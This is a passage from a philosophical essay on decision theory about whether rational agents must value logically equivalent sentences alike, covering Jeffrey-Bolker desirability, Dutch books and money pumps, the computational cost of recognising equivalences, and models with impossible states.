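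An agent with sentence-level values could similarly treat one very fine division as official if there were only finitely many basic sentences, because there would then be a finest division. With infinitely many, it can always divide a case again using a basic sentence it hasn't used yet. It would have to stop somewhere, and its values would then depend on where it stopped.

### The value of a tautology

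One axiom gives every tautology the same probability, but the averaging rule does not require every tautology to have the same desirability. Adding that requirement is enough to restore the whole equivalence condition, at least for sentences of positive probability.

Let φ and ψ be equivalent, with P(φ) = P(ψ) = x > 0. The sentence ¬φ is incompatible with both of them, and "φ ∨ ¬φ" and "ψ ∨ ¬φ" are both tautologies. By averaging,

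des(φ ∨ ¬φ) = x × des(φ) + (1 − x) × des(¬φ)

des(ψ ∨ ¬φ) = x × des(ψ) + (1 − x) × des(¬φ).

(If x = 1, the last term drops out of both lines.) Subtracting gives

des(φ) − des(ψ) = [des(φ ∨ ¬φ) − des(ψ ∨ ¬φ)] / x.

If all tautologies have the same value, the right-hand side is zero, and φ and ψ have the same value too.

Because of the division by x, equivalent sentences can also differ greatly in value even when all tautologies have nearly the same value. If no two tautologies differ by more than 0.001, two equivalent descriptions of winning a lottery at odds of one in a million can still differ by as much as 1,000.

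The derivation shows that giving all tautologies the same value is as strong an assumption as the equivalence condition itself. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions that some authors set the utility of logically necessary propositions at zero, and Broome does so for convenience. In Jeffrey's theory this only fixes the zero of the scale, because all tautologies are the same proposition. With sentences, one can still set the value of a single tautology at zero, but setting all the others at zero as well is a substantive assumption.

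There is a good reason to assume that all tautologies are equally desirable. An agent that obeys the probability axioms is certain of every tautology. If desirability measures how good it would be to learn that something is true, no tautology can be more desirable than another, because the agent would learn nothing from any of them. Their shared value marks the point between wanting something to be true and wanting it to be false. An agent that still ranks some tautologies above others must care about the sentences as strings of symbols.

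The result also holds in causal decision theory. Causal decision theorists think Jeffrey's formula is a bad guide when an act is evidence of a good outcome but doesn't help to bring it about, so they weigh outcomes by what the act would cause. Joyce shows that both approaches use the same averaging equation and differ only in which probabilities they use when supposing that the agent performs the act. Both kinds of probability obey the ordinary axioms, so if tautologies are equally good under the supposition, the same subtraction shows that equivalent sentences are too.

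### Ways to keep equivalents apart

An agent that values some equivalent sentences differently must either value tautologies differently, give up averaging, or give up the probability axioms.

We can still calculate desirabilities in the same way when tautologies differ in value, but they no longer give us a common neutral point. In the earlier example, let ¬A have probability 0.4 and desirability −7.5. Then "A ∨ ¬A" has desirability 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 7.5 = 0. If we write A out in two parts, its desirability is 6 instead of 5, so the corresponding tautology has desirability 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 7.5 = 0.6. A prospect with desirability 0.3 is good news compared with the first tautology and bad news compared with the second, so it is no longer clear whether the agent wants it to be true.

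Giving up averaging altogether is drastic, because averaging connects the value of an option with the values of the ways it might turn out. In an example from *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty should rank "one or the other" between them. Without any form of averaging, they could rank it above both.

The agent could keep this weaker requirement, which is Bolker's non-numerical version of averaging, and give up only the exact weights. Suppose it also values all tautologies equally. If φ is better than a tautology, then ¬φ must be worse than one, because "φ ∨ ¬φ" lies between them. But "ψ ∨ ¬φ" is also a tautology, so ψ must be better than a tautology, since ¬φ is worse. The same reasoning works if φ is worse than a tautology or level with one. Two equivalent sentences must therefore both be better than a tautology,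 both be worse or both be level with one, but they can differ in how much better or worse they are.

Another way to weaken averaging is to give tautologies no value at all. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that ordinary talk about desire may favour this option, since it sounds odd to ask how strongly someone wants what they are certain of. This blocks the original derivation, but a similar one uses a sentence that is only nearly certain. Let R be what remains of ¬A after removing a case with a probability of 0.001. Then "A ∨ R" has a probability of 0.999 and isn't a tautology, so averaging applies to it. Replacing A with its two-part form still changes the value of "A ∨ R" by about 0.6. If the agent agrees that the value of a sentence approaches neutral as its probability approaches 1, the argument goes through again in the limit.

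An agent that gives up the probability axioms can be more confident in one sentence than in its equivalent. Tversky and Koehler's support theory allows this for a description and its unpacked form. But if the agent keeps averaging and values all tautologies at zero, its values are still not free. Each of φ and ψ has to balance the same ¬φ:

P(φ) × des(φ) = −P(¬φ) × des(¬φ) = P(ψ) × des(ψ).

(Dividing by the sum of the two weights keeps this a true average when the probabilities don't add up. A total of zero stays zero.) A difference in value now requires an opposite difference in probability. If A is worth 5, and its two-part form is worth 6 and has probability 0.6, then A must have probability 0.72, even though its two parts have probability 0.3 each.

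This last choice suits an agent that hasn't noticed an equivalence, because its beliefs don't fully conform to logic. If the agent recognizes every equivalence but still cares about wording, it is more fitting to let tautologies differ in value.

### What Bolker's theorem requires

So far the probabilities and desirabilities have been taken as given. In Jeffrey's theory they are supposed to come from the agent's preferences, through the representation theorem proved in Bolker's *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966). Both the existence and uniqueness parts of the theorem concern a Boolean algebra that is atomless (without smallest nonzero elements) and complete. In a complete algebra, every collection of mutually incompatible elements has a disjunction, even if the collection is infinite.

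Merging equivalent sentences gives an atomless algebra if there are infinitely many basic sentences, but not a complete one. Suppose that the basic sentences say of each toss in an endless series that the coin lands heads. Consider the claim that the first head comes on an odd-numbered toss, which is the disjunction of

heads on toss 1

tails on tosses 1 and 2, heads on toss 3

tails on tosses 1 to 4, heads on toss 5

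and so on. Each line is a sentence of the language, but the whole disjunction is not. To serve as the disjunction, a sentence would have to be the strongest one that every line implies. Take any finite sentence that they all imply. It mentions only some of the tosses, say none after toss N, so it must be true whenever the first N tosses all land tails, whatever happens later. It therefore allows the first head to come on some even-numbered toss after N. Ruling out one such toss gives a stronger sentence that every line still implies, so there is no strongest one.

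Adding this one disjunction to the language wouldn't be enough. An infinite list of incompatible sentences has uncountably many subcollections, and in a complete algebra each has its own disjunction. A countable language has only countably many finite sentences, so it can't express all these disjunctions.

Hajek (2011) states the probability axioms for a language that allows countable combinations, and so infinitely long sentences. This language can express the claim about odd-numbered tosses, but it can also express a conjunction that gives the result of every toss. Nothing divides such a conjunction further, so the algebra has smallest elements, or atoms. If the coin is fair, each of these conjunctions has probability zero, so treating every sentence of probability zero as the contradiction removes them and leaves an algebra that is both complete and atomless. Broome uses essentially the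 same structure for the examples in his paper. He builds it from subsets of a line segment, counting any two as one if they differ by a set of length zero, and remarks that unfortunately no simpler structure exists.

This repair merges more than the equivalence condition does. "At least one toss lands heads" becomes the same element as a tautology, although it is logically possible for every toss to land tails. Bolker's version of averaging would have required this anyway. If A is better than B, "A or B" must be strictly worse than A, but if B has probability zero, "A or B" has the same value as A. Broome reports Bolker's defence that a person can leave out whatever they give probability zero.

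The preferences of an agent with a countable language can still fit Jeffrey's formula if its ranking of finite sentences is part of some larger ranking that meets Bolker's conditions. Joyce recommends reading similar axioms about belief this way, as requiring only that a person's opinions could be extended coherently. But the existence of such a larger ranking is an extra assumption about the agent's preferences, and it still requires merging logically equivalent sentences.

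Even with a complete and atomless algebra, preferences usually don't determine the probabilities. Put the tautology at zero. If P and des represent a ranking, then so do

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + c × des(A))

des′(A) = des(A) / (1 + c × des(A))

for any number c that keeps 1 + c × des(A) positive throughout. One can also multiply all the desirabilities by a positive number. These are the only alternatives, so probabilities are unique only if desirability has no upper or lower limit. On merged sentences, changing c never separates equivalents, because they are the same element. On unmerged sentences it can. Here is the earlier example again, alongside the numbers for c = −0.05, assuming that nothing is worth 20 or more:

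| Sentence | P | des | P′ | des′ |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| A ∧ B | 0.30 | 10 | 0.15 | 20 |
| A ∧ ¬B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.27 | 2.22 |
| A | 0.60 | 5 | 0.45 | 6.67 |
| (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B) | 0.60 | 6 | 0.42 | 8.57 |
| ¬A | 0.40 | −7.5 | 0.55 | −5.45 |
| A ∨ ¬A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ((A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B)) ∨ ¬A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

Both pairs of columns rank the sentences in the same order, satisfy the averaging rule, and give probabilities that are additive over incompatible sentences. According to P and des, the agent is certain of both tautologies and equally confident in A and its two-part form, but cares how they are worded. According to P′ and des′, it is only 97 per cent sure of the longer tautology and thinks A more likely than its two-part form. So preferences alone may not show whether an agent cares about wording or is unsure of the logic. We could rule out P′ by insisting that every tautology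 has probability 1, but that would assume the agent knows the logic.

For the ordinary case, Joyce proposes putting separate conditions on how confident the agent is in one thing compared with another, instead of trying to derive its beliefs from its preferences. If those comparisons and the preferences fit together in the right way, they determine the probabilities. For an agent with preferences over sentences, this would mean finding out directly whether it is more confident in A than in A's two-part form.

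## Losing money on equivalent sentences, and the cost of avoiding it

One defense of the equivalence condition is that agents who violate it can lose money. If an agent prices or ranks two equivalent sentences differently, a trader who knows they are equivalent may be able to offer it a series of trades in which it loses money and gets nothing in return. This argument needs more assumptions for preferences than for beliefs.

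### Two prices for one bet

Treat an agent's probability for a sentence as the price at which it will buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Suppose p and q are equivalent, and the agent's prices are $0.70 for p and $0.50 for q. A bookie sells it a bet on p and buys a bet on q from it:

| | p and q both true | p and q both false |
|--|--|--|
| Agent buys the bet on p for $0.70 | +$0.30 | −$0.70 |
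| Agent sells the bet on q for $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The agent loses $0.20 on each pair of bets whatever happens, so a thousand pairs cost it $200. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) defines beliefs as coherent if no series of bets that fits them would lose money in every possible state of the world.

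Whether the trade looks like a loss depends on which states the agent considers possible. The table has two columns because p and q can't differ in truth. An agent that doesn't know this would add two more columns, one where p is true and q is false, in which it wins $0.80, and one where q is true and p is false, in which it loses $1.20. Its prices imply that the first case is 20 percentage points more likely than the second, so it would calculate the expected value of the pair of bets as exactly zero. Given its beliefs, the agent has no reason to refuse the trade.

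Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookie needs only one bet, rather than two, if the bookie knows a logical fact that the agent doesn't. They think a good reasoner with no efficient way to guess a distant digit of π should be about 10 per cent confident that it is a 7. A bookie who has computed the digit and found that it is a 4 can sell this reasoner, for $0.10, a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and will never have to pay out. The reasoner loses in every logically possible state, so the most sensible price available to it counts as incoherent. A price of zero would have been coherent, but without computing the digit the reasoner could only have chosen it by luck.

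### Paying for the same thing twice

For preferences, the usual argument involves a trade that the agent will make repeatedly. In the earlier example, the agent valued A at 5 and its two-part form, "(A and B) or (A and not B)", at 6. Suppose one unit of desirability is worth $1 to the agent, and it owns a contract guaranteeing that A will be true.

1. A trader offers to replace this contract with one guaranteeing the two-part sentence, for $0.50. The agent accepts, because it gains 1 and pays 0.50.
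2. The trader shows the agent that the two-part sentence is equivalent to A, so all it has is a guarantee of A.
3. The agent agrees, values what it has at 5, and pays another $0.50 to replace it.

What the trader has to deliver never changes, and the agent goes on paying.

We can also run the argument with a third prospect, R, which the agent values at 5.5. The agent pays $0.25 to trade A for R, then $0.25 to trade R for the two-part sentence. The trader then points out that the agent is back where it started. Each trade gives the agent something different, so it can't say that it only bought a new description.

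Both versions make three assumptions. The trader must be able to redescribe what the agent holds without paying. The agent must be willing to trade repeatedly, since a single round costs it only $0.50. An agent that foresees the later rounds might refuse the first. The trader must also know that the sentences are equivalent, because otherwise exchanging the contracts could leave the trader with a different obligation.

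An agent that doesn't know the two sentences are equivalent pays the first $0.50. The trader then has to reveal the equivalence to continue, but an agent whose values even roughly follow Jeffrey's theory will stop preferring either sentence once it learns this, so the third step fails. If the trader keeps quiet instead, the agent has the sentence it prefers and won't give it up for nothing. The agent therefore pays one fee for each equivalence it hasn't noticed, rather than paying repeatedly as it would in a money pump.

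The fees can still add up, because any language with "not" and "or" contains infinitely many equivalences. Unlike the trader, the bookie doesn't have to explain anything for the bets on p and q to work, and so can sell the same losing pair repeatedly until the agent finds out. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that a limited reasoner will lose some money this way and require only that no efficiently computable trading strategy can win without limit while risking a bounded amount.

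An agent might instead know that the two sentences are equivalent and still prefer the longer one. Lipman mentions such agents in a footnote to the paper with the blackboard example but sets them aside. This agent knows in the first step that both contracts guarantee the same thing and pays because it likes the longer wording, so the trader tells it nothing new in the second step.

Whether the agent pays again depends on what its preference is about. If it values its contract according to the most recent description anyone gave, the trader can take all its money by repeatedly redescribing the contract. But if it values the words printed on the contract, it has no reason to pay again for words it already has. Its single payment is like paying extra for a number plate that spells a name, which nobody considers being cheated even though the plate gives no extra right to drive.

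### What the agent bought

The reply that the agent bought what it values stops the pump, but it does so by changing what the agent has preferences about. "The contract says A" and "the contract says (A and B) or (A and not B)" are not equivalent, just as the coach's two remarks about the basketball player are not, so an agent can prefer one to the other and still satisfy the equivalence condition.

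If the agent cares about A itself and not about the contract, the trader seems to have nothing to sell the agent, because whatever makes A true also makes the two-part sentence true.

Someone might answer, as Bermúdez does with framed outcomes, that A's being true under one wording is a different outcome from A's being true under another. John Broome discusses this kind of move using the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This looks like a cycle. But Maurice can distinguish staying home when the alternative was Rome from staying home when the alternative was mountaineering, which might seem cowardly. His ranking is then

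home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering,

and there is no cycle. Broome's worry is that if people may always split outcomes like this, transitivity (the rule that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z) no longer rules anything out. Broome's remedy is close to the rule suggested for Agamemnon's frames: two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might justify splitting "staying at home", but a change of spelling wouldn't justify splitting A from not-not-A.

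*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies to Broome. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the agent, so it doesn't address whether that description is legitimate. If Maurice cares about cowardice, theorists should include cowardice in the outcomes before they apply the axioms. By the same reasoning, they should include wording for an agent that cares about wording. This seems right as an account of what the axioms do, but it means we can't use the axioms to judge whether caring about wording is reasonable.

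Coherence still rules out some preferences when every sentence is treated as its own outcome. An agent that prefers p to q, q to r and r to p, where these are three particular strings, will still pay to trade round in a circle. But we lose nearly every connection between different strings, including the one between A and not-not-A. If the agent may also treat the same string as a new outcome each time it comes up, its preferences no longer form a circle, and Broome's objection applies in full.

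### What checking every equivalence would take

If we require an agent to treat every pair of logically equivalent sentences alike, it has to recognise which sentences are equivalent, or at least behave as if it did.

In propositional logic, we can check mechanically whether two formulas are equivalent. We write out a truth table with one row for each combination of true and false for their variables, and check whether the formulas agree in every row. Two formulas with 40 variables between them need 2⁴⁰ rows, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that checks a billion rows a second would take about 18 minutes. With 80 variables, it would take about 38 million years.

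Programs called SAT solvers can avoid writing out the table, and they handle many formulas with far more than 80 variables. But they don't do well on every formula, which is to be expected because deciding propositional equivalence is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For equivalence, a single row in which the formulas disagree is enough. "Complete" means that every other problem in coNP can be efficiently turned into this one. So an algorithm that decided every case of equivalence in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the formulas' length) would let us solve every problem in coNP in polynomial time. That would imply P = NP, which means that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution to a problem, it can also quickly find one.

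First-order logic adds "for all" and "there exists", and no algorithm can correctly decide whether two sentences are equivalent in every case, however long it runs. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this in 1936. If two first-order sentences are equivalent, a program that goes through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof that they are. If they aren't equivalent, the program may run forever, and an agent waiting for the result can't tell whether it should wait longer.

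MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, gives some reason to think that ordinary traders may find it easier to exploit an agent than the agent finds it to protect itself. Suppose an agent sets prices for bets on whether propositional formulas are satisfiable, meaning that at least one row of the truth table makes them true. A formula is unsatisfiable when it is equivalent to a contradiction, so good prices require the agent to recognise these equivalences. MacFie uses an earlier result in complexity theory to show that, unless P = NP, if the agent sets its prices in polynomial time, some polynomial-time trader gains more than a fixed amount for infinitely many formula lengths.

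This is weaker than a Dutch book, because the trader might lose money at other lengths. But it gives us less reason to think that only an omniscient bookie could exploit the agent. The trader only has to find formulas that the agent gets wrong, which it can do without being good at deciding whether formulas are satisfiable in general.

### Savage's remote digit

Savage saw the problem with demanding full coherence. In a 1967 passage that opens *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991), he describes a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To follow the theory completely, this person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize.

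Suppose a bet pays $10 if the digit is 7, and a person may buy or sell it for $1. Without computing the digit, they expect to gain nothing by buying or selling. If they compute it first, they have a one in ten chance of buying and gaining $9, and a nine in ten chance of selling and keeping $1. The computation is therefore worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = $1.80 to them. If it costs $5, they should not do it. The $1 price is incoherent, but making it coherent would cost more than the person expects to gain.

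An agent who weighs the effort of thinking against the benefit must also think about how much to think, then about how long to spend deciding that, and so on. Lipman shows that a theorist can build a model in which this regress stops, with every way of thinking further already among the agent's options. To build it, the theorist may have to continue past every finite stage of the regress. The agent doesn't go through these stages and just picks what seems best. This makes it consistent to study agents with limited rationality as people who choose well given what they perceive, but it doesn't give the person with the bet a procedure for deciding when to stop thinking.

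If rationality requires full coherence, nobody who uses a finite computer or a brain is rational. Garber finds this absurd, because failing to know the smallest prime above a million should be no more irrational than failing to know how many volumes the Library of Congress has. But if we drop coherence altogether, Garber says, we have no standard for an agent's beliefs at a given time, and the theory becomes an idealised psychology. Making coherence a long-term goal doesn't help much, because the theorems of probability would then apply only once the agent had finished thinking.

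### Weaker standards of coherence

Ian Hacking's reply to Savage, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), makes coherence depend on what the agent knows. A person can know that p is true and that p implies q without having inferred q, so something that logic rules out may still be possible for them. Hacking requires the agent to give equivalent sentences the same probability once it knows they are equivalent, and its probabilities must add up for sentences it knows to be incompatible. Lipman credits Hacking with the first discussion of thinking as a process that eliminates inconsistent states.

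Garber objects to making coherence relative to logical knowledge because this provides little of the mathematical structure that makes probability useful and brings the difficult notion of knowledge into the theory. Garber instead keeps the usual definition of coherence and changes the states. A scientist working on a particular problem uses a small language made for it, which might contain a hypothesis h, some evidence e, and the sentence "h entails e". In this language, all three are basic sentences without internal structure, so every way of making them true or false counts as a possible state, including states where "h entails e" is false even though h does entail e.

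Garber developed this to explain how scientists can support new theories with old evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for a new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the oddity for more than half a century, so Einstein didn't learn it in 1915. What could still raise Einstein's confidence was discovering the logical connection. In Garber's numerical example the scientist is certain of e and has these probabilities:

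| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|--|--|--|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The probability of h is 0.4. When the scientist learns that h entails e, only the first column remains, and the probability of h rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

The scientist must still be certain of every tautology in the small language. Garber also requires that "h entails e" behave like a statement of entailment, so the scientist must be certain that if h is true and h entails e, then e is true. Garber proves that even with this extra condition, almost every sentence of the form "A entails B" can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

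Like the weaker background theory, this lets the person at Lipman's blackboard doubt the digit but still requires them to give A and its two-part form the same probability. With three basic sentences, a truth table has only eight rows. But Garber's proof allows infinitely many basic sentences, so the agent must recognise tautologies of any length, which is the coNP-complete problem again.

The new definition also doesn't stop the bookie from making money. A bookie who knows that h entails e can buy a bet on "h entails e" from the scientist for $0.40 and collect $1. Garber doesn't count this as a sure loss, because the sentence is false in one of the scientist's states, but the scientist still loses $0.60. Garber's standard only requires the scientist's probabilities to be consistent with each other, which doesn't protect the scientist from traders who know more.

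Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) also restricts the agent to a finite set of sentences. The agent's probabilities must respect the logical connections that it can establish within that set with the resources it has. "The digit is 1" and "1 = 2" can therefore have different probabilities as long as the set leaves out the calculation that connects them. If the agent adds the steps of that calculation, coherence may require it to revise its probabilities.

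Hacking, Garber and Gaifman all wrote about belief. Their standards excuse an agent that values two sentences differently because it hasn't noticed they are equivalent, but they don't support an agent that has noticed and still prefers one of them.

### Better theorem provers

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. An agent with access to such a system will recognise more equivalences before it trades, and with less work. Savage's person might find it worthwhile to settle a question that once took too much work. A computer can check many of these proofs, so the agent doesn't have to trust whoever found them. It can ask a trader to prove that two contracts are equivalent, then check the proof with much less work than finding one would take.

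Traders can use theorem provers too, though. An agent's losses depend on how much more logic its trading partners know than it does, so an agent with an old theorem prover may lose more as everyone else's improves. And a theorem prover won't change the preferences of an agent that already knows two sentences are equivalent and still cares about the wording.

Better provers also can't remove the worst cases. Unless NP = coNP, any proof system whose proofs a computer can check efficiently has some propositional equivalences whose shortest proofs grow faster than any fixed power of the length of the formulas. In first-order logic, no algorithm can calculate an upper limit on the length of an equivalence's shortest proof.

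These limits matter because a trader who wants to exploit an agent will choose the sentences, and MacFie's result suggests that ones the agent misjudges need not be hard to find. The limits would matter less if the agent only met sentences that came up in its work, since most of those may be easy.

Some of the limits don't depend on open questions about P and NP. Presburger arithmetic is a theory of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and an algorithm can decide every statement in it. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in the 1970s that any such algorithm must sometimes take at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on statements of length n, where c is a fixed positive number. Two statements A and B in this theory are equivalent exactly when "A if and only if B" is true, so deciding equivalence is just as hard.

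## Keeping expected utility by adding impossible states

An agent that cannot check every equivalence will sometimes prefer a bet on one sentence to the same bet on a logically equivalent sentence. Standard expected utility theory can't describe this agent, because no state in the theory makes one sentence true and the other false. A fairly conservative repair is to add such states and leave the rest of the theory alone.

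The idea of adding impossible states came from the logic of knowledge. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, Hintikka (1975) tried to free the 1962 model of knowledge from logical omniscience by including some worlds that break the laws of logic. Hintikka called them "impossible possible worlds" because they are logically impossible but the agent hasn't ruled them out. In decision theory, these worlds become impossible states and need probabilities. Savage derived the probabilities of ordinary states from preferences, which raises the question of whether we can also derive the impossible states and their probabilities from preferences.

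### Ranking programs

Blume and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for agents that rank programs such as "if t then a else b". Here t is a test, a yes-or-no sentence about the world. There are finitely many primitive tests, such as "the economy will be strong next year", and the agent can build others from them with "not" and "and". There are also finitely many primitive choices, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM". Programs can sit inside other programs, as in

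if t₁ then a₁ else (if t₂ then a₂ else a₃).

The agent ranks these strings, and the theorem has to produce the states and outcomes.

The agent also has a theory, AX, the set of tests it takes to be true. An atom assigns true or false to every primitive test, so n primitive tests give 2ⁿ atoms. The agent ignores atoms that contradict AX. In each remaining atom, every program leads to exactly one primitive choice. The program above leads to a₁ if t₁ is true, to a₂ if t₁ is false and t₂ is true, and to a₃ if both are false.

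The main axiom, cancellation, compares two lists of programs. Here x and y are prizes:

| | t is true | t is false |
|--|--|--|
| List 1: x | x | x |
| List 1: y | y | y |
| List 2: if t then x else y | x | y |
| List 2: if t then y else x | y | x |

In each column, both lists contain one x and one y. The lists therefore contain the same choices overall, so the agent shouldn't prefer every program in List 1 to its partner in List 2. If it likes "x" at least as much as "if t then x else y", it must like "if t then y else x" at least as much as "y". The axiom generalises this to lists of any length. Suppose two lists yield the same primitive choices in every atom, counting repeats, and each program in the first list except the last is at least as good as its partner in the second. Then the last program in the second list is at least as good as the last in the first.

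Cancellation implies that preferences are transitive. It also implies that if two programs do the same thing whenever t is false, the preference between them doesn't depend on what that thing is. Savage needed a separate axiom for this.

By Theorem 4 in the paper, a complete ranking of programs satisfies cancellation if and only if there are states, outcomes, a probability function and a utility function for which the agent ranks programs by expected utility. The atoms that fit AX can serve as the states. If the agent can't compare some programs, a stronger version of cancellation gives a similar result with several probability functions or several utility functions, and the agent ranks one program at least as high as another only when its expected utility is at least as high under all of them.

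### The return of the equivalence condition

Although these agents rank strings, cancellation makes them treat equivalent strings alike. Suppose two programs, a and b, lead to the same primitive choice in every atom. Then a list containing only a matches a list containing only b, so by cancellation b is at least as good as a. Swapping the lists shows that a is at least as good as b, so the agent is indifferent. This result, Proposition 5, covers every logical equivalence between tests, because the ordinary rules for "not" and "and" determine the result of a compound test in each atom.

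Blume and colleagues give an example of two equivalent tests that only someone good at manipulating formulas would recognise as equivalent:

F = (t₁ ∧ t₂) ∨ t₃

G = ¬((¬t₁ ∧ ¬t₃) ∨ (¬t₂ ∧ ¬t₃)).

Suppose, for example, that a firm gets a licence if it has paid a fee (t₁) and passed an inspection (t₂), or if it has an exemption (t₃). F is this condition as stated. G is the condition that the firm doesn't lack both a paid fee and an exemption, and doesn't lack both a passed inspection and an exemption. By Proposition 5, the agent must be indifferent between "if F then x else y" and "if G then x else y".

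To remove this requirement, Blume and colleagues stop deriving the truth of compound tests from the truth of their parts. They choose a finite set of tests that programs may use, and let a state be any way of labelling each test in the set "true" or "false", even if the labels are logically inconsistent. They replace atoms with these truth assignments throughout, and their theorems still hold.

If F and G are the only tests in the set, there are four truth assignments, and two of them are impossible. Suppose that prize x is worth 1 and y is worth 0, and that the agent has these probabilities:

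| State | Probability | Value of the bet on F | Value of the bet on G |
|--|--|--|--|
| F true, G true | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| F true, G false (impossible) | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| F false, G true (impossible) | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| F false, G false | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of the bet on F is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65, and that of the bet on G is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. The agent therefore prefers the bet on F, and the difference of 0.15 comes entirely from the impossible states.

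Blume and colleagues suggest measuring the strength of a framing effect by the probability that the two tests differ, which is 0.25 here. This measure can be positive even when the agent's preference shows no framing effect. If both impossible states had probability 0.20, the agent would be indifferent between the bets, just like an agent that knew the equivalence, but it would still assign probability 0.40 to F and G differing.

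Now suppose the agent works through the eight rows of the truth table and rules out the impossible states. If it updates in the usual way, the state where both tests are true gets a probability of 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6, and each bet is worth 0.6. The preference disappears, as it should if the agent had merely failed to notice the equivalence.

Merely accepting the sentence "F if and only if G" doesn't have this effect. When states obey ordinary logic, adding the sentence to AX removes every state in which F and G differ. Once impossible states are included, the sentence is just another string with its own label, so a truth assignment can label it and F true but G false. The agent can therefore accept the equivalence and still prefer the bet on F, like the tortoise in Lewis Carroll's dialogue, who grants the premises but won't draw the conclusion. The preference disappears only if the agent also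 gives zero probability to states where the equivalence is labeled true but F and G have different labels.

### What the added states cost

The agent's preferences say very little about the probabilities of these states. Blume and colleagues give the example of an agent with one test and two primitive choices, whose ranking from best to worst is

a, (if t then a else b), (if t then b else a), b.

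This ranking is consistent with any probability for t above one half and any utilities that put a above b. Similarly, preferring the bet on F to the bet on G shows only that the agent gives more weight to "F without G" than to "G without F". Weights of 0.20 and 0.05 fit this preference, and so do 0.40 and 0.01. Savage obtained unique probabilities by requiring preferences over uncountably many acts, but Blume and colleagues want a theory about the finitely many options an agent might consider.

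The number of states also grows quickly. Three primitive tests give eight atoms, however many compound tests the agent builds from them. The number of truth assignments can double with every test the agent uses, including compound ones, so twenty tests can give 1,048,576 states. The agent could assign most of these probability zero, but the theory doesn't determine which.

The agent must still value two programs equally if they match on every truth assignment. For example, it can't prefer "if F then x else x" to "x". This requirement is much easier to meet than recognising every equivalence between formulas. The agent can check whether two programs match by comparing each branch of one with each branch of the other, so the number of comparisons is at most the product of their branch counts.

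This leaves the agent's logic oddly uneven. Consider two ways of writing out the licence rule using only the primitive tests:

if t₁ then (if t₂ then x else (if t₃ then x else y)) else (if t₃ then x else y)

if t₃ then x else (if t₁ then (if t₂ then x else y) else y).

Suppose the agent's tests include t₁, t₂ and t₃ as well as F and G. The two programs match on every truth assignment, so the agent must be indifferent between them. But it may prefer a bet on F to a bet on G, although the two bets express the same rule. The model allows any mistake about the logic inside a test but none about the logic of "if … then … else". Comparing branches is easy, but it doesn't avoid the difficulty of checking formulas, because a program that spells out a formula in branches can be enormously longer than the formula.

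### Getting impossible states from preferences

Lipman had used impossible states in decision theory several years earlier. Like Blume and colleagues, Lipman doesn't assume the states in advance. He has three objections to the alternative, which is to keep Savage's theory and allow inconsistent states.

Savage's agent must rank every possible act, so adding states gives it more acts to rank. Suppose someone can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2 and thinks each digit could be anything from 0 to 9. Only one state is logically possible, but Lipman counts at least 100,000 states in the enlarged model, and allowing every combination of digits would take 10^10,000 states. This is an odd way to model people with limited reasoning, because it requires them to compare vastly more options.

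Some of the states are also hard to justify. Suppose the box in Lipman's example holds f(1) dollars, where f(x) = 200x, and someone who understands multiplication doesn't see that it holds $200. The model must then include a state in which 200 times 1 is not 200.

Lipman's most important objection is that Savage's axioms require people to have sensible preferences after learning that any given event has occurred, and some events in the enlarged model are impossible. Suppose someone must choose one of three envelopes after learning that a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a. There is no reason to expect this person to have sensible preferences, or any preferences at all.

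Lipman therefore begins with the possible states and with ordinary acts defined on them. The agent may receive information in the form of sentences, and ranks the acts for each consistent set of sentences. If two sets are logically equivalent but lead to different rankings, the agent evidently hasn't treated them as equivalent. In that case, Lipman adds a state in which one set is true and the other isn't.

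Suppose a trader is thinking of buying shares in the firm that needs a licence. Buying gains 10 if the firm gets the licence and loses 20 if it doesn't, and not buying gains nothing. The trader buys on hearing F but not on hearing G, although F and G are true in the same possible states. We can represent this with an impossible state in which G is true, F is false and buying loses 20. If, on hearing G, the trader thinks this state and the state where the firm gets its licence are equally likely, buying has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so it is better not to buy. On hearing F, the trader excludes the impossible state and expects to gain 10 by buying. In Jeffrey's terms, F is better news than G, because the trader gains 10 by acting on F and nothing by acting on G.

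This approach answers all three objections. The trader ranks only ordinary acts and receives only consistent information. The impossible state is in the model because the trader's choices require it.

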